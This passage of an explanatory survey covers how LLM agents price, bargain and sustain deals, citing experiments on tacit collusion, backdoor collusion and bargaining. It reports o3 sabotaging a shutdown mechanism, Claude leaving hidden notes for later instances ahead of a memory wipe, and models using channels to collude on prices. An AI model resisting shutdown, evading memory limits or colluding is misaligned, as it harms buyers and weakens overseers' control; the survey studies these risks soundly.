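GPT-5-mini went further in Keppo and colleagues' market, where two patient agents charged $2.31, more than the monopoly price. The price stayed above the monopoly level when the agents differed in patience ($2.00) or in data ($2.09). Prices this high hurt buyers and do little for sellers, who earn only about 7% more at $2.31 than at the competitive price. The model was not simply solving the textbook game, since two impatient agents charged $1.05, far below the benchmark.

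Lee compared cheap models from four companies, with four sellers in each market. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT-5 nano captured none of it, because their prices drifted to an average of $2.62 and drove customers away. Mixing the models did not reliably help buyers. Two sellers using Gemini and two using Claude captured 92%, while four sellers each using a different company's model captured 2%.

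### Can a supplier sell collusion?

Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a company sells pricing agents that keep prices high. Its customers would then collude without having agreed to. An agent's value to one seller depends on which agents other sellers buy, so economists can study the choice of software as a game.

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models AI providers that each advise many clients and care about their clients' combined payoff. If the clients interact only once, sharing a provider changes the outcome only when that provider advises more than one side of the same interaction.

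In one of Koh and Hadfield's examples, a large provider advises 90% of the players in a game that resembles a single round of pricing, and a small competitor advises the rest. With 5 added to every payoff to make the numbers positive, two players who hold back get 3 each and two who undercut get 1 each. If only one undercuts, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The large provider tells its clients to hold back, and they average 2.7. Clients of the small provider are told to undercut and average 4.6, so a player would rather be one of them.

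The pricing experiments follow the same pattern. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents did the most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents. When Fish and colleagues gave two competing agents different instructions, the one told about the benefits of a lower price earned more.

A supplier could keep its customers if it could punish those who leave. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, compare an intermediary without that power to one that can make everyone else punish a defector. In the two-shop example, a shop that drops a supplier without that power and undercuts the other shop earns $80 instead of $50. If the supplier can make the other shop match the cut at once, the shop that leaves earns only $30, so both shops stay. Shaki and colleagues prove that in repeated play, providers can sustain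 almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

Backdoor collusion is therefore possible in theory, but a supplier would need a dominant share of the market or a way to punish defectors. None of the experiments included a supplier that deliberately designed its agents to keep prices high. A shared supplier could also raise prices by accident if copies of its model all make the same mistake, as buying agents can.

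In the closest real case, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, the settlement targets the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing algorithms.

### Remedies and the law

Online platforms can make undercutting more profitable by sending more customers to cheaper sellers, a remedy that Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest have studied. If this raised the one-off profit from undercutting in the two-shop example from $80 to $110, the threshold for restraint would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. But a platform may not want lower prices. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents.

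Limits on data sharing make price cuts harder to detect. They will not help when prices are high because agents have not explored enough alternatives, and they can backfire if they cover the wrong data. Keppo and colleagues cite research in which restricting competing firms' data about consumers harmed those consumers. Rental records reveal both what competitors charge and what tenants are willing to pay, so a regulator cannot easily restrict one kind of information without the other.

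Telling agents not to collude has inconsistent results. In Keppo and colleagues' test, this instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's price to $1.04, barely above cost. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiments, where sellers chose quantities instead of prices, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared several remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1. Without a remedy, agents with Fish and colleagues' high-price instructions charged $1.73. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the price to $1.58. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, based on how much and for how long they had overcharged, lowered it to $1.51. Adding a third seller that chose random prices around $1.47 lowered it the most, to $1.33, which was below the benchmark of $1.38 for that market,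 but a regulator would have to find someone willing to run such a business. Garra ran each condition only seven times.

Competition law generally requires an agreement, so tacit collusion by itself is usually legal. The legal position is different when agents can talk to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used communication channels to collude. Without such messages, it is hard to show that anyone intended to fix prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not, and a well-meaning shopkeeper might have believed that answer.

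Enforcers are nevertheless taking an interest. In 2025 the European Commission issued a call for tenders on "Modern pricing and risks of collusion", cited in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026). Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But the RealPage settlement deals with non-public data, and sellers' agents can reach the same high prices by watching public prices.

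Extending liability to those sellers would raise the problem of whom to blame. In Lee's markets, a rule that punished whoever raised the price first would often have penalized the Gemini sellers, while the rivals that slightly undercut them kept most of the gain.

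## How agents bargain, and what makes their deals hold

When two parties negotiate alone, the one who minds failure less tends to get the better price. A buyer who knows that the seller needs cash by Friday will make a low offer, because the seller will accept it. In 1960 Thomas Schelling pointed out that the seller can gain by sending a delegate with different incentives. If the delegate loses nothing when talks fail, the buyer has to offer more.

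In 1987, Fershtman and Judd applied the same idea to competing firms. An owner can gain by hiring a manager who cares about something other than the firm's profit. When firms compete on price, a manager reluctant to cut prices is useful because the rival can then charge more too. Both firms benefit, as the slow and fast sellers did in the pricing market. In bargaining over a fixed sum, whatever one side gains from a tougher delegate comes from the other side, and both lose if the talks fail.

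This strategy soon reaches a limit with human delegates. A company can pay its negotiator a bonus for a high price, but the negotiator will still want to keep the job and go home on time. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents relax this limit, because a principal can in theory choose their preferences quite freely. They suggest studying this as a preference selection game, in which principals first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. They think this freedom could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys surplus, but they do not solve the game.

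### How tough agents waste surplus

An invented example shows how that could happen. Two principals stand to share a surplus of $100, and each gives its agent a minimum demand of either $30 or $70. Agents never accept less than their minimum, and they split equally whatever remains after both minimums. A principal then earns the following:

| | Rival's agent is modest ($30) | Rival's agent is tough ($70) |
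|---|---|---|
| Own agent is modest ($30) | $50 | $30 |
| Own agent is tough ($70) | $70 | $0 |

If both principals use modest agents, either could gain $20 by switching to a tough one, so this is not an equilibrium. A tough agent facing a modest one is an equilibrium, and it wastes nothing. But each principal would prefer to have the tough agent, and if they choose at the same time, neither knows who should give way.

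The game also has an equilibrium in which both principals choose at random, each picking a tough agent 40% of the time. If the rival is tough with probability p, a tough agent earns 70(1 − p) on average and a modest one earns 30p + 50(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.4. The deal fails when both agents are tough, which happens 16% of the time, and each principal expects $42 instead of $50.

More extreme preferences make this worse. If the possible minimums are $10 and $90, each principal is tough with probability 0.8, 64% of deals fail, and each side gets only $18 on average. A program could convincingly refuse $89 out of $100, which few people could do.

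This waste can be avoided if principals can also choose a minimum of $50, because it is an equilibrium for both to do so. A principal who then raised the minimum to $70 would get no deal, and one who lowered it to $30 would get only $40.

Tough preferences help a principal only if the other side can observe them and the principal cannot take them back. A modest agent accepts $30 because it knows its opponent will never take less than $70. If agents could not check each other's preferences, any agent could claim to be tough, and the others would have little reason to believe it. If principals could change their agents' preferences, two principals whose tough agents had reached a deadlock would both want to lower their demands, and anyone who expected this would not take the original demands seriously.

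Editing a prompt takes seconds, so committing an AI agent to a set of preferences may be harder than choosing them. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents will accept changes to their preferences, and cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. An agent that resisted changes would make its principal's commitment more believable, but the principal would lose control of it.

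### Redirecting threats

Negotiators also make threats, and carrying one out can leave both sides worse off than a failed deal would. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) test a way to limit this damage in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a local market. If Bob's agent refuses and Alice goes ahead, Alice is $100 poorer and Bob's business suffers.

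A surrogate goal is an extra goal that directs such threats at something harmless. Bob could make the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on hostile adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of getting her way, and carrying out the threat wouldn't harm Bob. But Alice has to believe that the agent cares equally about both, and even then she has no particular reason to prefer the harmless threat.

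Oesterheld and colleagues tried this in 101 scenarios with older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Describing the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. A three-step procedure worked much better. The model detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary one, and answered the rewritten version in a fresh context that did not mention surrogate goals. Extra training produced the desired responses about as well, but it changed the models' behaviour more when money might burn without anyone having made a threat. Neither method would help the two tough agents above, because their principals lose the deal itself.

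### From Rubinstein's theory to real goods

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model shows how patience affects a bargain when both sides know everything relevant. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing how to split $100, and each round of delay makes the money worth less to them. Suppose the buyer's discount factor is 0.9 per round and the seller's is 0.4. Whoever proposes offers the other side just enough that it has no reason to wait. If b is what the buyer keeps when proposing and s is what the seller keeps when proposing, then b = 100 − 0.4s and s = 100 − 0.9b. Solving these gives about $94 for b and $16 for s, so the more patient buyer gets $94 when proposing first and $84 when the seller does. If both discount factors were 0.9, whoever went first would get about $53.

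Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 experiment by Deng and colleagues in which language models bargained roughly as this theory predicts. Later experiments have used newer models and, in one case, real belongings.

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent then traded with a $100 budget, without consulting that person. In the market whose deals counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model.

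Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. In one case Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The people Haiku represented did not seem to notice that they had got worse deals. People rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Competition between suppliers will do little for principals who cannot tell that they have a worse agent. One person's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the person already owned. Anthropic took this as a sign of how well Claude had guessed the person's tastes, but it also illustrates the choice-preference gap.

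Some participants asked for tough bargaining, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that difference disappeared once Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices.

This result does not refute the idea of a race to the bottom, because *Project Deal* differed from the preference selection game in several ways. An instruction to haggle hard sets an agent's negotiating style but does not commit it to walk away from offers below $70, and the other side's agent did not see the instruction. An agent whose talks failed could look elsewhere among more than 500 items. The principals were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially adversarial.

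### When only one side knows what a deal is worth

Rubinstein's bargainers agree at once because they know how much there is to share. Real buyers usually know better than sellers how much a good is worth to them. Suppose a lamp costs a shop $30, and the shop thinks the buyer is equally likely to value it at $35 or $50. Asking $50 earns the shop $10 on average, compared with $5 from asking $35. The shop therefore asks for $50, and half the time it loses a sale that would have created $5 of surplus.

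In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba under this kind of uncertainty. A buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity and payment for a wholesale order, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The agents agreed in 98.9% of the main negotiations, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. After discounting for delay, they obtained 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% in equilibrium, and they lost most of the rest because deals were slow, with very little lost to failed negotiations.

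Weaker models also made outright mistakes. Those in the lowest of three tiers agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. But a stronger model did not always get a larger share. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google, so Opus's advantage over Haiku may not carry over to agents from different companies.

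Patience had the largest effect on how the agents split the surplus. Liang and Xu told each agent both sides' discount factors, which measure patience. When top models from different companies met, buyers got 81% of the surplus if their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 46% if the factors were reversed. Theory predicts 91% and 13%, so the split changed in the right direction but was more even than predicted.

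A principal can also write a prompt with a discount factor different from its own, which is close to the first stage of the preference selection game. For sellers whose true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average when the prompt overstated their patience by giving a factor of 0.9, which is consistent with Schelling's argument. But for buyers whose true factor was 0.9, five models did better when the prompt understated their patience. Liang and Xu varied one side's prompt at a time, so they didn't test what would happen if both principals chose strategically.

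Two experiments with people suggest that bargaining agents can also create surplus. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips whose values were mostly private. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, achieved 62%. Purpose-built statistical agents did best, with up to 80% across the versions, even though they made selfish proposals that others often rejected. Each game had nine turns, so a rejected proposal did little harm. Tough bargaining wastes far more of the possible gains when the parties have only one chance to agree.

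In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people AI help in a similar game, either as advice, as feedback on their own proposals, or as a delegate that could act for them. Groups gained significantly more surplus only when they had access to the delegate, but 44% of people liked the adviser best and only 19% preferred the delegate. People who received advice often changed or ignored good proposals. The delegates also raised surplus by 21.6% for people who were not using them, because they made better offers available to everyone.

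Speed could also be an advantage. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, lets researchers study how customers' and businesses' agents find each other, negotiate and complete purchases, and how easily they are manipulated. If a buying agent's bias towards the first option makes it take the first acceptable offer, the seller who answers fastest wins the sale, even if a better offer would have arrived a second later. Sellers would then have a reason to invest in quick replies instead of lower prices.

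### Agents that can read each other's code

After agents agree on a deal, one of them may still gain by breaking it. Courts can help only if there is somebody to sue, and the threat of a price war works only if the parties expect to meet again. Software offers another possible way to make the deal hold.

Suppose two agents meet once and each promises to deliver something. As in the example of the large and small AI providers, each earns $3 if both keep their promises and $1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns $5 and the other earns nothing. Each agent earns more by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat. Economists call this a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

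In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that the result changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's program. For example, a program can keep its promise if the other program is identical to it, and cheat otherwise. If two principals both submit this program, they earn $3 each. A principal who switches to a different program will be cheated and can earn at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

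A single extra space in one of the programs would break this arrangement. Today's agents also run on models with billions of parameters, which many developers keep secret. And each side would need proof that the code it had read was the code running. Hadfield and Koh point to work by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer on agents that instead act on predictions of what the other will do. If each agent predicts by simulating the other, they need a rule for when to stop, or the simulations will go on forever.

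Readable code would also help dishonest traders. Two sellers could use the same trick to keep prices high in a single round, without threatening a later price war. A principal could also use it to prove that its agent would never accept less than $70, which the race to the bottom requires.

Agents that run on the same model might cooperate without reading any code, because each can predict the other. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, warn that the reason they cooperate matters. An agent that helps a copy of itself because it values the copy's success can be expected to keep helping when their interests conflict, while one that helps only because they share a goal can be expected to stop. Buyers and sellers have conflicting interests, so an agent that values its copy's success might give away its principal's money. Perrault and Wilder also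 find that current models can behave very differently when the framing of a task changes, which makes their cooperation hard to rely on.

### What agents remember

A designer can also choose what an agent remembers. Hadfield and Koh note that an agent might gain by not recording something, since ignorance can be an advantage in a negotiation. An agent that never reads counteroffers, for instance, is hard to talk down. Agents may also try to get around limits on their memory. In a safety test, Claude expected its memory to be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

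In *Research Statement*, Koh argues that the standard way of modelling imperfect memory in games is needlessly restrictive. In an unpublished paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a "memory correlated equilibrium", which combines a game with a memory structure that gives each player private information about where in the game it is. This information can be random and can be correlated across players. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that such equilibria exist and apply them to cooperation and to hold-up problems, in which one side invests first and the other then demands better terms.

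Forgetting can help agents keep to a deal. Suppose the two shops that earn $50 a week at a high price will compete for exactly ten weeks. In the last week each would undercut the other, because no punishment can follow. Knowing this, they would also undercut in week nine, and so on back to the first week. Now suppose their agents never know which week it is, but do learn whether anyone has undercut before. Undercutting gains $30 at once and loses $20 in every remaining week. On average 4.5 weeks remain, so an agent expects undercutting to lose $60 overall and keeps its price high. Here forgetting benefits the shops at their customers' expense, but the same design could keep two trading partners honest.

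### Records that agents can erase

Traders who rarely meet the same partner twice need some record of how others have behaved. Hadfield and Koh ask how long such records should last, and whether an agent should be permanently blacklisted for breaking one contract, perhaps by accident. Long-lasting records can also lead too much business to go to a few agents with established, favourable histories. Without reliable infrastructure, agents might erase or falsify their records.

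Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies what happens when players can erase entries in their records but cannot invent them. For example, an online seller might pay unhappy customers to delete their reviews. Pei cites a study of eBay in which only 0.07% of reviews were negative, although a survey found that far more buyers were dissatisfied.

Players who can erase bad entries never have to let their record get worse, so they will be honest only if honesty improves it. Suppose cheating saves an agent $2 per deal, and the best possible record is worth $20 more than an empty one. The agent then has reason to be honest at most about ten times, which is 1% of the time over 1,000 deals. After that, it can cheat and delete the evidence. Pei proves that players who stay in the market long enough will almost never cooperate, however patient they are.

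Players with shorter careers can do better under some conditions. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, newcomers cooperate with established players to earn a good record, and established players cheat everyone. This works only if established players are few enough that becoming one is worth the effort. It also requires that players find it more worthwhile to cooperate with someone who cheats than with someone who cooperates. If the opposite holds, as when buyers order more from a seller whose goods are reliable, Pei finds no cooperation in equilibria that are robust to small private differences in payoffs.

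AI agents can run indefinitely, so they could easily fall into the long-lived group. But Pei's model assumes that partners cannot see how many deals an agent has made. A registry could show them by logging every transaction, even without its outcome. This would matter because 40 good reviews are much less impressive if the agent has made 1,000 deals.
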